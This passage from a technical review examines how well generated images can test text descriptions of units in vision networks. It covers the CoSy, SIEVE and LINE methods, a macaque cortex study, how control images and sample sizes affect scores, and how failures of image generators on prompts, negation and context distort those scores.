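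The benchmark covered 50 random units from a late layer of each of six models. Each cell of the table gives the average AUC, then the average MAD. Places365 is a dataset of scenes, and DINO is a method for training without labels.

| Model and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
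| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |

MILAN scored near chance on several models, partly because it produces descriptions such as "similar patterns" that a generator can hardly depict. INVERT had a higher AUC than CLIP-Dissect on four of the six models and tied on one, but CLIP-Dissect had the higher MAD on five. Kopf and colleagues suggest that INVERT may benefit from choosing its descriptions by AUC. It computes that AUC on photographs rather than generated images, but a class that separates well from the rest in one set is likely to do so in the other.

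Some of the gaps are also too small to matter. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, INVERT's lead of 0.01 is smaller than the sampling error expected with 50 units. But its lead of 0.11 on ViT-B/16 is about three times the expected error, and CLIP-Dissect's lead of 0.22 on DINO is more than five times the expected error.

In a separate experiment on ResNet18, Kopf and colleagues compared units from four successive layers and the output layer. They added a fourth method, FALCON, which matches crops of the top-activating images to captions from the web. All four methods generally scored lower on the earlier layers, more clearly in MAD than in AUC. MILAN and FALCON stayed near an AUC of 0.5. FALCON normally describes only units that pass its filters, and just 27 units in three layers passed. Kopf and colleagues turned the filters off to obtain 50 units per layer, but even on the units that had passed,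 FALCON scored lower than INVERT and CLIP-Dissect.

Units in early layers tend to respond to edges, colours and simple textures, but the methods often described them with the names of objects. Wrong descriptions are therefore one likely reason for the fall. Even a correct description would have trouble scoring well in these layers, because the control images are also full of edges and colours. For example, if a unit fires only on images with a blue patch, and half of the photographs in the dataset have one, then every generated image of a blue patch would activate the unit, but so would half of the controls. The correct description would then get an AUC of 0.75, with ties counted as half. A low score in an early layer can come from a bad description, a poor generated image or a very common concept, and CoSy alone does not distinguish between these causes.

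### SIEVE and the activation rate

CoSy scores descriptions that other methods have already produced. Ji and colleagues made testing on generated images part of the description method itself. Their system, SIEVE (March 2026), works as follows:

- **Select.** For each unit, the program divides the 99th percentile of its activations on photographs by the median. A high ratio means that the unit responds strongly to a few images and weakly to the rest. Units with a ratio below 10 drop out, and the top 20 images of each remaining unit go on to the next step.
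- **Cluster.** The program crops each image to the region where the unit is most active and groups similar crops.
- **Hypothesise.** CLIP compares the crops in each group with a list of concepts and proposes the two that match best on average.
- **Verify.** A generator draws several images of each proposed concept, and the program measures how many of them activate the unit strongly.

The last step uses the activation rate, the share of generated images that exceed a threshold $T$:

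$$\mathrm{AR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[b_j > T]$$

Only 1% of the photographs exceed $T$, so random photographs would have an activation rate of about 1%. The activation rate therefore estimates sufficiency under a strict definition of firing. It can differ greatly from the AUC. For example, if every generated image falls at the 95th percentile of the photographs, the AUC is 0.95 but the activation rate is zero.

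For one ResNet18 unit, SIEVE proposed both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards" based on the unit's top-activating images. Generated images of the coat had an activation rate of 0.98 and those of the beards 0.26, so SIEVE rejected "small round beards". Without the generated images, there would have been little reason to prefer one concept to the other.

On late-layer units of ResNet-50, SIEVE's descriptions had a mean activation rate of 86.29%. The best competing method, CLIP-Dissect, reached 57.91%. Describe-and-Dissect, which has a language model summarise captions of image crops, reached 51.46%, and MILAN reached 46.10%. On a ResNet18 trained on Places365, SIEVE reached 85.82% and CLIP-Dissect reached 58.32%.

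The comparison partly reflects which concepts SIEVE counts. SIEVE computes the mean activation rate of all its proposed concepts, discards those below the mean, and calculates a new mean from the rest. If four concepts have rates of 0.98, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.26, their mean is 0.685. Discarding the two below it raises the mean to 0.94, although none of the descriptions has improved. Some filtering is legitimate, since the purpose of verification is to reject bad descriptions. But a method that rejects descriptions by their activation rate will naturally do well when the final score is also the activation rate.

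Ji and colleagues measured the contribution of each step by leaving it out:

| Steps included | Mean activation rate |
|---|---|
| None of selection, clustering and verification | 45.57% |
| Clustering and verification | 77.90% |
| Selection and verification | 81.52% |
| Selection and clustering | 72.87% |
| All three | 86.29% |

Without verification, SIEVE's lead over CLIP-Dissect shrinks from 28 points to 15. The smaller lead is probably a better estimate of how much SIEVE's proposals improve on the earlier ones, but it may still be too high, because selection removes units that have no clear preference and are presumably harder to describe. Moving the cut-off between 4 and 12 barely changed the mean activation rate, which stayed between 85.6% and 86.3%.

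A cleaner comparison would apply the same filter to every method's descriptions and compute the final score on new images, generated with different seeds. If the filtering images are reused for the final score, some descriptions pass the filter and score well only because those images happened to excite the unit. Each method's results should also include the number of units left without a description, since a stricter filter can raise the average by rejecting more descriptions.

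### Searching with the generator that sets the test

LINE, a method by Zaigrajew and colleagues, uses a unit's responses to generated images to search for a description as well as to score it. A language model reads a list of concepts with their scores and proposes a new one. Stable Diffusion XL generates five images of it, and the unit's average activation on these becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a summary, the concept with the highest score becomes the description. For one unit, the list began with entries such as "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search arrived at "weightlifting". Zaigrajew and colleagues chose average activation over AUC because AUC often reaches its maximum and then can't separate good candidates from better ones.

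LINE had an average CoSy AUC of 0.95 on 100 units from each of six models, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.82 for INVERT and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect. (A software bug affected Describe-and-Dissect on the two transformers.) But LINE looks for descriptions whose Stable Diffusion XL pictures activate the unit, and CoSy tests those descriptions on more Stable Diffusion XL pictures. A description could score well because of something the generator tends to add, for instance if its pictures of weightlifting always include the same kind of metal rack and the unit responds to the rack.

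Zaigrajew and colleagues tested whether LINE benefits from sharing an image generator with the CoSy benchmark. They had LINE search with a different generator, FLUX, while the benchmark kept the old one. LINE's CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. The two versions of LINE did about equally well in an evaluation that used only photographs, so sharing a generator appears to inflate the CoSy score without improving the descriptions.

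The evaluation on photographs used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to rate how well each photograph in the validation set matched the description. The score was the correlation between these ratings and the unit's activations. LINE averaged 0.047, Describe-and-Dissect 0.041, and CLIP-Dissect and INVERT 0.024 each. LINE still came first overall, but Describe-and-Dissect beat it on both models trained on Places365, where CoSy had ranked LINE higher.

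These correlations are very low (the maximum is 1), even though the AUCs look almost perfect. SigLIP's ratings are noisy, which lowers every correlation. Correlation also covers the whole dataset, whereas the AUC can be high for a description that leaves out most of what activates the unit, as in the golden-retriever example.

A method's score also depends on its vocabulary. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that the original benchmark had added the names of dataset classes to the word lists of its competing methods, and they removed those names. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect then had an AUC of 0.87, compared with the 0.95 that Kopf and colleagues had reported, and INVERT had 0.88, compared with 0.96. The two papers tested different random units, so the word lists may not account for the whole difference. Class names still give a method an advantage, because the vision model has learned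 to recognise those classes.

Other recent papers combine a CoSy-style test with evidence from photographs. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports the mean activation on generated images, their AUC against random images, and a score for whether activations on real images rise with SigLIP's estimate of the concept. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) measures each feature's response to generated positive and negative images. It also uses CLIP to compare the description with the active regions of top-activating photographs from a set not used to write the description. Combining these tests is sensible because Oikarinen and colleagues found that both CoSy scores often barely change when a description is too narrow.

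### Descriptions of what excites and what suppresses

All the tests so far measure what raises a unit's activation. Neurons in the brain often fire at a steady baseline rate, and some images push them below it, so a full description should cover both increases and decreases. *Letting the neural code speak* covers both for neurons in areas V1 and V4 of the macaque visual cortex. V1 is an early stage that responds mainly to edges and fine patterns, and V4 is a later stage that responds to combinations of shape, colour and texture.

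The study ran its tests on "digital twins", networks that predict how each recorded neuron would respond to any image. A twin consists of features from an image-recognition network and a separate output for each neuron, so testing one of these outputs is much like testing a vision unit. For each neuron, the procedure was:

1. The twin predicts the response to each of 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and the program picks the 15 with the highest and the 15 with the lowest responses.
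2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a multimodal language model, writes a detailed caption for each photograph. It then condenses the captions from each end into a description, one for excitation and one for suppression.
3. Gemini turns each description into 15 varied prompts, and the generator Imagen 4.0 draws the pictures.
4. The program rotates each picture through a full circle, shifts it by up to 1.5% of its width or height and rescales it by up to 10%. It keeps the version with the highest predicted response, or the lowest for suppression.
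5. The program finds where that response falls among the responses to the 1.2 million photographs.

The researchers included the fourth step because descriptions give little detail about exact position and angle, and a V1 neuron tuned to vertical edges may not respond to a slanted one. They also applied the search to random photographs to check that it was not producing extreme responses by itself. They tested suppression only in neurons with enough baseline activity to suppress.

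The table shows the share of neurons whose response to a picture fell in the top 5% or 1% of responses to photographs for excitation, or in the bottom 5% or 1% for suppression.

| Area and description | Neurons | Extreme 5%, generated | Extreme 5%, random | Extreme 1%, generated | Extreme 1%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, excitation | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppression | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
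| V1, excitation | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppression | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The figures for generated images count only the best picture for each neuron, so this test is more lenient than an average over all the pictures. By chance, the best of 15 random photographs would fall in the top 5% for about 54% of neurons, since $1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$. The random-image figures are much lower than that, so they probably do not come from picking the best of 15. The 56.6% for V1 suppression is close to what chance would give. The stricter columns are more convincing. Chance would put the best of 15 in the extreme 1% for about 14% of neurons, and the search over rotations and shifts would raise that somewhat, but the generated images reached it for 48% to 84%.

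V1 suppression may be harder to describe because many unrelated images fail to match a neuron's preferred edge, and one short text can't list them all. Language also has few words for exact angles and spacings. The researchers could not tell whether the difficulty came from the language, the captions or the generator.

The results depend on the twins' predictions, since nobody showed the generated pictures to the monkeys. The study kept only neurons whose responses the twin predicted well, which were 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4. The neurons left out may also be harder to describe. The photographs are from ImageNet, and the twin, the captioning model and the generator all learned from similar images, so some of the agreement may come from biases they share. Random ImageNet photographs did much worse on the same twin, so shared biases are unlikely to explain all of the agreement.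 The study did not test pictures far from ImageNet, such as drawings or scientific images.

Reaching the top 1% is also a modest goal, because the descriptions are based on the 15 most activating photographs, which are the top 0.00125% of the collection. The study does not directly compare the generated images with those photographs.

### How the controls change the score

A description's score depends on which control images the generated images are compared with. In the example above, generated images with activations of 0.35 and 0.5 had an AUC of 0.875 and a MAD of 1.36 against random photographs. If the controls are instead near-miss images with activations of 0.3, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.55, the AUC falls to 0.5, which is chance level, and the MAD falls to 0, even though the unit and the generated images are the same.

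MAD also depends on how rarely the unit fires. For example, two units might each output either 0 or 1 and fire on half of the generated images. If the first fires on 10% of the control photographs, its MAD is about 1.3. If the second fires on 0.1% of them, its MAD is about 16, mainly because its control activations hardly vary. If a benchmark averages MAD over a mixture of units, a few that rarely fire can dominate the result. The AUC is less sensitive to firing rate. With ties counted as half, it is 0.70 for the first unit and 0.75 for the second.

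Using photographs as controls for generated images adds another difference between the two sets. Kopf and colleagues found that generated images activate output units slightly more than photographs of the same class do. A description could gain a little from that even if the concept contributed nothing. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) avoids the problem by generating images for every candidate label and comparing the unit's responses to them. If $r(k)$ is the unit's average activation on images of label $k$, the score is

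$$\phi(k) = \frac{r(k) - \min_t r(t)}{\max_t r(t) - \min_t r(t)}$$

where $t$ runs over all the candidate labels. The best label scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Because all the images come from the same generator, any effect common to generated images largely cancels out. The list of candidates does the work of near-miss images if it contains similar concepts, such as "wolf" and "fox" alongside "dog".

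However, the scale is relative. If a unit's average activations are 0.11 for "dog", 0.10 for "car" and 0.09 for "tree", "dog" scores 1 even though the unit hardly distinguishes the three. And if the right concept is missing from the list, a wrong one will still score 1. Comparing the best label with photographs as well would catch the first problem, because a unit that barely responds to "dog" would have a low AUC.

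The table sets the scores side by side.

| Score | Generated images compared with | What makes no difference to the score |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | Each control photograph | How far a generated image exceeds a photograph |
| Mean activation difference | Average and spread of the controls | Whether many images respond or a few respond very strongly |
| Activation rate | Value that 1% of photographs exceed | How far an image is above or below that value |
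| Position among candidate labels | Generated images of the other labels | Whether the best label excites the unit strongly |
| Percentile of the best image | All the photographs | Every generated image except the best |

Oikarinen and colleagues compared several of these scores on units with known concepts, using labelled data and model-estimated labels rather than generated images. Correlation did best in this test, reaching 0.88 on a scale where 1 means that every correct pairing of unit and description outranks every wrong one. Sufficiency above a threshold (which the activation rate estimates) reached 0.80, AUC 0.76, and the difference in means 0.70.

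### How many images to generate

More images make a score more precise, with diminishing returns. If the share of images that would activate the unit is $p$, the standard error of the activation rate from $m$ independent images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. For the AUC, a useful reference is a description unrelated to the unit, for which each generated image falls at a random percentile of the photographs. With tens of thousands of controls, the AUC is the average of these percentiles, so its standard error is about $0.29/\sqrt{m}$.

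| Generated images | Standard error of an activation rate of 58% | Standard error of an AUC at chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 0.13 |
| 15 | 13 points | 0.07 |
| 50 | 7 points | 0.04 |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 0.02 |

LINE uses five images per candidate, which is enough to discard a poor concept during a search but not to compare two good ones. Fifty images are enough to show that one description is far better than another. When a study averages over many units, the number of units usually matters more than the number of images per unit, because scores vary far more between units than between repeated tests of the same unit.

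The standard errors assume the images are independent, but images generated from the same prompt are not. CoSy's standard prompt always specifies a close-up, so fifty images may show little about how a unit responds to a small bow tie across a room. LINE varies the viewpoint and lighting in its prompts, and the macaque study uses a language model to write 15 different scenes. Varying the prompt lets the same number of images cover more of the situations the description includes, which adding seeds to a single prompt can't do.

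The time needed to generate images was a serious limit in 2024. Kopf and colleagues needed about 12 minutes to make 50 images for each of three descriptions on three graphics processors. At that rate, the 900 descriptions in their main benchmark would take 60 hours. Image generation still accounts for 88% of LINE's computing time, and Zaigrajew and colleagues recommend a smaller or faster generator for describing many units.

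## When the generated image does not show what the description says

A description can get a low score because it is wrong or because the generated images do not show what it describes. If "bow tie" is correct but the generator leaves the bow tie out of half the images, the unit stays inactive on those images and the score is too low. Conversely, if the generator adds a face to every bow tie image, "bow tie" can score well for a unit that responds to faces rather than bow ties. Prompt adherence, the degree to which a generated image shows what its prompt describes, therefore affects every score in the previous section.

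### How missing concepts lower the score

The AUC is an average over the generated images. Each image contributes the share of control images that it beats. Suppose that a share $q$ of the generated images shows the concept. Let $A_1$ be the AUC of those images alone and $A_0$ the AUC of the rest. Splitting the average into two groups gives

$$\mathrm{AUC} = q\,A_1 + (1-q)\,A_0$$

For a correct description, $A_1$ might be 0.95. If the failed images excite the unit no more than random photographs do, $A_0$ is 0.5. With 60% of the images showing the concept, the expected AUC is $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$. A less accurate description with an AUC of 0.85 would rank higher if every generated image showed its concept.

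The mean activation difference and the activation rate are also averages over the generated images, so the same rule applies to them. If the activation rate is 0.90 on correct pictures and 0.01 on failed ones, the overall rate is 0.54 when $q$ is 0.6. SIEVE drops concepts whose activation rate is below the mean, so it can reject a correct concept that its generator renders badly.

The controls can be faulty too. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019), a machine-learning paper, treats both the positive and the negative set as mixtures of true positives and true negatives. If a share $r$ of the controls shows the concept, and the failed pictures resemble ordinary controls, the formula becomes

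$$\mathrm{AUC} = \tfrac12 + (q-r)\left(A_1 - \tfrac12\right)$$

With $q = 0.6$ and $r = 0.1$, the AUC of 0.95 falls to about 0.73.

Dilution is probably small for plain class names, but it is more of a problem for longer descriptions. In CoSy's check on ResNet18, true class names had an average AUC of 0.98. If the pictures that failed to show the class scored 0.5, at least 96% of the pictures must have shown it, since $A_1$ can't exceed 1. The true share could be lower because some failures may score above 0.5. For example, a picture of the wrong breed of terrier would still excite a terrier unit.

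### Which prompts generators get wrong

GenEval, a 2023 benchmark, has 553 short prompts about everyday objects. A detector and CLIP check whether each picture has the right objects, colours, counts and positions. The table gives scores that *Mage-Flow* lists for four generators.

| Task | GPT-Image-1 | Nano-Banana-Pro | FLUX.2-dev | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
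| Two objects | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Count | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Colour of one object | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Relative position | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

When a prompt asks for a single object, these generators almost always draw it. They have more trouble with attribute binding, which means giving each object its own attributes. For example, a generator asked for a red bow tie and a black jacket may draw a black bow tie and a red jacket. The image then has both garments and both colors but no red bow tie, so a unit that responds to red bow ties should not be expected to fire.

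Some of the errors in the table come from the automatic judge. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected over 23,000 human judgments of GenEval images from eight generators. People accepted 93.1% of the images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, while the automatic judge accepted only 75.4%. Human acceptance rose to 96.7% when a language model first added detail to the prompts, a step called rewriting. People accepted 56.6% of the images from Stable Diffusion XL, which CoSy and LINE use.

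Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2, a successor to GenEval with 800 harder prompts. Each prompt combines three to ten "atoms", which are objects, attributes, counts or relations. For example, "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five atoms. The table gives the percentage of atoms and of whole prompts that each generator got right, as judged by humans.

| Generator | Atoms | Whole prompts | Atoms, rewritten | Whole prompts, rewritten |
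|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 31.0 | 84.4 | 32.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 26.8 | 85.3 | 35.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0 | 15.3 | 80.4 | 29.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45.3 | 4.3 | – | – |

Small error rates on individual atoms add up across a prompt. If each atom succeeded independently 85.3% of the time, about 38% of the prompts would come out entirely right, close to Qwen-Image's 35.8%. Qwen-Image drew the requested objects 99% of the time but put them in the right relative positions only 60% of the time. The leading generators were also weak at counting and at verbs such as "chasing".

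Newer open models also score lower on counts and positions than they do overall. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training generators, reports automatic GenEval 2 scores for FLUX.2-dev of 83.2 overall, 66.2 for counts and 73.3 for positions. Qwen-Image-2512 scored 78.0 overall, 67.1 for counts and 59.6 for positions.

T2I-CompBench++, another widely used benchmark, covers colour, shape and texture binding, 2D and 3D positions, other relations, counts and complex scenes. Its validation set has 2,394 prompts, according to *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026). By default, the original T2I-CompBench uses a question-answering model to judge colours and an object detector to judge positions and counts, according to *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026). T2I-CoReBench tests composition separately from reasoning, and relations were the hardest part of composition for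 both GPT-Image-1 and Qwen-Image. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports that GPT-Image-1 scored 84.1 on prompts with several objects and 72.7 on prompts with several relations, while Qwen-Image scored 81.4 and 65.6.

How well an image matches its description depends heavily on the generator. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated how well images from 18 generators matched their prompts, on a scale of 1 to 10. GPT Image 2 averaged 8.96, Qwen-Image-2512 averaged 5.62 and the original Qwen-Image averaged 3.04. A description that fails with an older open model may therefore be worth retesting with a stronger one.

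### Prompts with "not" and "without"

Image generators handle negation badly. This matters for unit testing because some description methods produce labels such as "water and not river", and because researchers may want near-miss images such as "a man in a suit without a bow tie".

In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) paired prompts that ask for a concept with prompts that exclude it. In a human study, the excluded concept was still visible in 87.3% of the images that FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 generated from negated prompts. If near-miss images failed at that rate, a correct description with an AUC of 0.95 would score only about 0.56 against them, even if every positive image showed the concept. The description would seem to lack specificity because most of the near-misses actually showed the concept.

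GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image did better than three open models, but not well enough to rely on. The paper's automatic measure is how strongly a concept appears when the prompt requests it, minus how strongly it appears when the prompt excludes it. A perfect generator would score 1. These two scored about 0.09, and the open models scored between 0.02 and 0.04.

Colours are especially hard to exclude. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven generator configurations on matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Accuracy on colours fell from 85.0% when the prompt asked for a colour to 31.3% when it excluded one. Across the whole benchmark, 41.5% of the unmet requirements were cases where the image showed exactly what the prompt had forbidden. Some of the successes may also have been luck, since a generator that ignores "non-" can still draw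 a blue cup.

Naming a replacement works somewhat better than negation. In Gautam and colleagues' tests, FLUX.2 scored 0.058 when the prompt used an opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean", and 0.027 when it used words like "no" or "not". So for a near-miss image, "a man in a suit with an open collar" is a safer prompt than "without a bow tie". Many diffusion programs also accept a separate negative prompt. Its text replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance, so each step moves the picture away from the unwanted concept, and the generator doesn't have to interpret the word "without".

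### Descriptions that are hard to draw

MILAN's near-chance scores in the CoSy benchmark are hard to interpret because an image generator can hardly draw some of MILAN's descriptions. Kopf and colleagues cite "similar patterns", "white areas" and "nothing" as examples. They attribute the difficulty partly to the descriptions themselves, arguing that an explanation should be understandable to people.

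That argument fits some of the examples better than others. The description "nothing" gives a reader almost no information about a unit. "Similar patterns" describes a relation between several images, so no single picture can show it. But "white areas" is clear enough that a person could quickly sort photographs by it, and a short program could count the white pixels. If Stable Diffusion XL generates a snowy landscape or a white room from the phrase, the unit's response depends on the snow or the furniture as well as the whiteness, so a low score on those pictures is weak evidence against the description.

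Dilution can't explain all of MILAN's results. If the failed pictures score 0.5 and the correct ones score higher, the average would be above 0.5. MILAN averaged 0.44 on the ImageNet ResNet-50, so on average its pictures activated the units less than random photographs did. Either many descriptions were wrong, or the failed pictures activated these units unusually weakly. The second is plausible in a late layer, where many units respond to objects and a picture of a blank surface contains little to activate them. With 50 units, the gap below 0.5 is also less than two standard errors, so chance may explain some of it.

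A fairer test of the description "white areas" would use photographs sorted by their share of white pixels, or rendered patches of known brightness. If the unit responds to those, the description is right and the generator was the problem, whereas a low score would count against MILAN.

Images generated from a very broad description may also show too little of what it covers. Kopf and colleagues generated 50 images for each of a series of terms, from "ladybug" and "pug" up through more general WordNet categories to "entity", and measured how similar the images for each term were. Broader terms did not consistently give more varied images. If 50 images of "animal" show only a narrow selection of animals, the test can miss the kinds that don't excite the unit.

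### Choosing a prompt template

Even a simple description can produce different pictures depending on the rest of the prompt. Kopf and colleagues compared five prompt templates with two generators, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade. They took 50 random classes from ImageNet and 50 from Places365, and generated 50 pictures of each class with every combination of template and generator. They then used CLIP to measure the similarity between the generated pictures and photographs of the same class. A similarity of 1 would mean that CLIP represents them identically. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion XL, and its last column shows the similarity among the generated pictures.

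| Words before the class name | To ImageNet photographs | To Places365 photographs | Among generated ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| "a painting of" | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| "photo of" | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| "realistic photo of" | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| "realistic photo of a close up of" | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

They concluded that close-up prompts suit datasets of objects and plain ones suit datasets of scenes. This makes sense, since a close-up of a kitchen may show only a tap. However, except for "a painting of", the templates differ by only 0.01 or 0.02, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. On ImageNet, the close-up template's pictures are 0.01 more similar to photographs than those from "photo of", but they are also more similar to each other (0.89 compared with 0.84). The close-up template may therefore be the worse choice for a test that should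 cover many kinds of bow tie.

Stable Cascade matched the photographs about as well on Places365 and slightly less well on ImageNet. Its pictures were much more similar to each other, with similarities of 0.92 to 0.94 among the ImageNet pictures.

CLIP similarity also doesn't directly measure whether a generated image shows what the description says. Many photographs of bow ties show men in suits, so a generated image of a man in a suit could be quite similar to them even if he isn't wearing a bow tie.

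### Context that the prompt did not request

An image generated from a prompt for a bow tie usually contains other things too. It may include a neck, a shirt collar, a suit and a face, because those appear with bow ties in the generator's training images. Any of them, rather than the bow tie, might activate the unit.

Suppose a unit detects shirt collars, with an AUC of 0.95 for images that have one and 0.5 for images that don't. If 90% of the generated images of bow ties also show a collar, the wrong description "bow tie" gets an AUC of about 0.91. Every image does show a bow tie, so checking whether the images match the prompt would not reveal the error.

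The score can also fall in the middle. If only 60% of the bow ties appear with collars, the AUC is 0.77, the same as in the earlier example where the description was right but 40% of the pictures lacked the concept. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs to record whether each image shows what the description names and what else it shows. If 30 of 50 pictures have collars and 20 don't, the researcher can compare the two groups. An AUC near 0.5 for bow ties without collars would count strongly against the description.

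More varied prompts make this comparison possible. Prompts such as "a bow tie on a wooden table", "a dog wearing a bow tie" and "a bow tie in a shop window" should break most of the association with collars, though the generator may still add a suit. Rewriting prompts with a language model improves adherence partly by adding detail, but if the model adds "elegant man in a tuxedo" to every prompt, it strengthens the association that the researcher wants to break.

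### Checking the images before scoring

Once a picture exists, a second model can check whether it shows the concept. There are three common kinds of checker:

- **Similarity models.** CLIP or a similar model compares the picture with the text and gives one number.
- **Object detectors.** A detector finds each object, and simple rules check its colour, count or position.
- **Question-answering models.** A vision-language model answers questions such as "Is there a bow tie?"

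A single similarity score is too coarse to detect many of these errors. In Gautam and colleagues' study, CLIP's average score for a concept differed by at most 0.004 between pictures meant to show it and pictures meant not to, while a question-answering model's scores differed by 0.09 to 0.16. Elfatairy and colleagues also found that similarity and reward scores agreed only weakly with human labels.

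Detectors are more precise but can become outdated. GenEval's judge was within about three points of the human score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Its fixed rules cause some of these errors. For example, a suitcase correctly drawn under a table may fail because the outlines of the two objects overlap too much. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval's judge had rejected and found 190 correct. The audit covered only rejected images, so it doesn't measure how many incorrect images the judge accepts.

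Question-answering models differ mainly in how they divide up the prompt. VQAScore puts the whole prompt into one question and takes the probability of "yes". TIFA has a language model write several questions and counts the correct answers. Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues introduced, asks one question about each of the $N$ atoms and combines the probabilities of the correct answers, $p_i$:

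$$s = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{1/N}$$

This geometric mean penalises a single failure heavily. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. On GenEval 2, Soft-TIFA ranked the picture that people had accepted above the one they had rejected in 94.5% of pairs, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. However, the earlier *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon et al., 2024) found that question-based methods did not significantly outperform CLIP similarity, particularly on hard errors that generators had made naturally.

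The wording of the question also affects the accuracy of the check. Elfatairy and colleagues measured how well several checkers agreed with the majority vote of three people on 600 images. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 100 when agreement is perfect. Their detector-based method scored 72.0 and the best question-answering model scored 74.3. When they asked "Is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "Is the bench wooden?", all eight question-answering models scored lower, by 1.3 to 18.8 points. To check a near-miss image, it is therefore better to ask whether there is a bow tie and expect the answer "no".

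Filtering helps even when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose 60% of the pictures show the concept, and the checker accepts 90% of those and 20% of the failures. About 87% of the accepted pictures then show the concept, and the expected AUC rises from 0.77 to 0.89. It stays below 0.95 because some failures remain. A checker may also accept large, centred bow ties more often than small ones, in which case the filtered score is weak evidence about the small ones.

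One could instead use the dilution formula to calculate $A_1$ from the observed AUC, but the result is sensitive to errors in $q$. With 50 images and a true $q$ of 0.6, the estimate of $q$ has a standard error of about 0.07. For an observed AUC of 0.77, an estimate of 0.67 gives an $A_1$ of 0.90, while an estimate of 0.53 gives 1.01, which is above the maximum possible AUC of 1. Scoring the accepted images directly avoids this problem, and generating replacements for the rejected ones restores the sample size.

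### Independent checks

A checker is most useful when its mistakes differ from those of the model under test. Suppose the unit belongs to CLIP, CLIP represents bow ties and hair ribbons in nearly the same way, and the generator draws ribbons by mistake. A checker that uses CLIP's image encoder accepts the ribbons as bow ties, and the unit fires on them for the same reason. The description "bow tie" then gets an excellent score even though none of the images show a bow tie. The method that produced the description may also use CLIP, as CLIP-Dissect does, and some generators, including FLUX.1-dev, use it to process the prompt.

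Using a detector or a vision-language model with a different image encoder reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because models trained on similar web images can share mistakes. A second checker gives some indication of how much the result depends on the first. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), an image-generation benchmark, repeated its evaluation with GPT-5.4 in place of Gemini-3-Pro. The top three generators stayed the same, but the next three changed order. For deciding which images to keep, agreement on a ranking is weaker evidence than agreement on individual images.

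People can provide a more independent check, but checking every picture takes many judgments. CoSy's main benchmark had 900 descriptions with 50 pictures each, so three judgments per picture would add up to 135,000. It is more practical to have people check a random sample, including pictures that the checker rejected, and use it to estimate the checker's error rates. People also disagree about borderline cases. All three annotators agreed on 85.1% of the pictures in Kamath and colleagues' GenEval study, but agreement was much lower when Gautam and colleagues asked people to rate excluded concepts.

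Testing the same description with several generators can expose a failure specific to one of them. If "bow tie" scores 0.6 with Stable Diffusion XL and 0.95 with a newer model, the older model's images probably caused the lower score, unless the newer images just contain more collars. Agreement between generators is less informative because many have the same weaknesses. For example, nine of the eleven configurations in Elfatairy and colleagues' benchmark did worse on a single negated requirement than on a single positive one.

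If a paper reports both the score and how well the images match the description, readers can judge how much the result depends on the images. The most useful figures are the share of images that show the concept, the AUC for those images alone, and the number of images used to calculate that AUC.

| Images that show the concept | AUC for those images | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Most | High | The description fits, or something that accompanies the concept excites the unit |
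| Most | Near 0.5 | The description is probably wrong |
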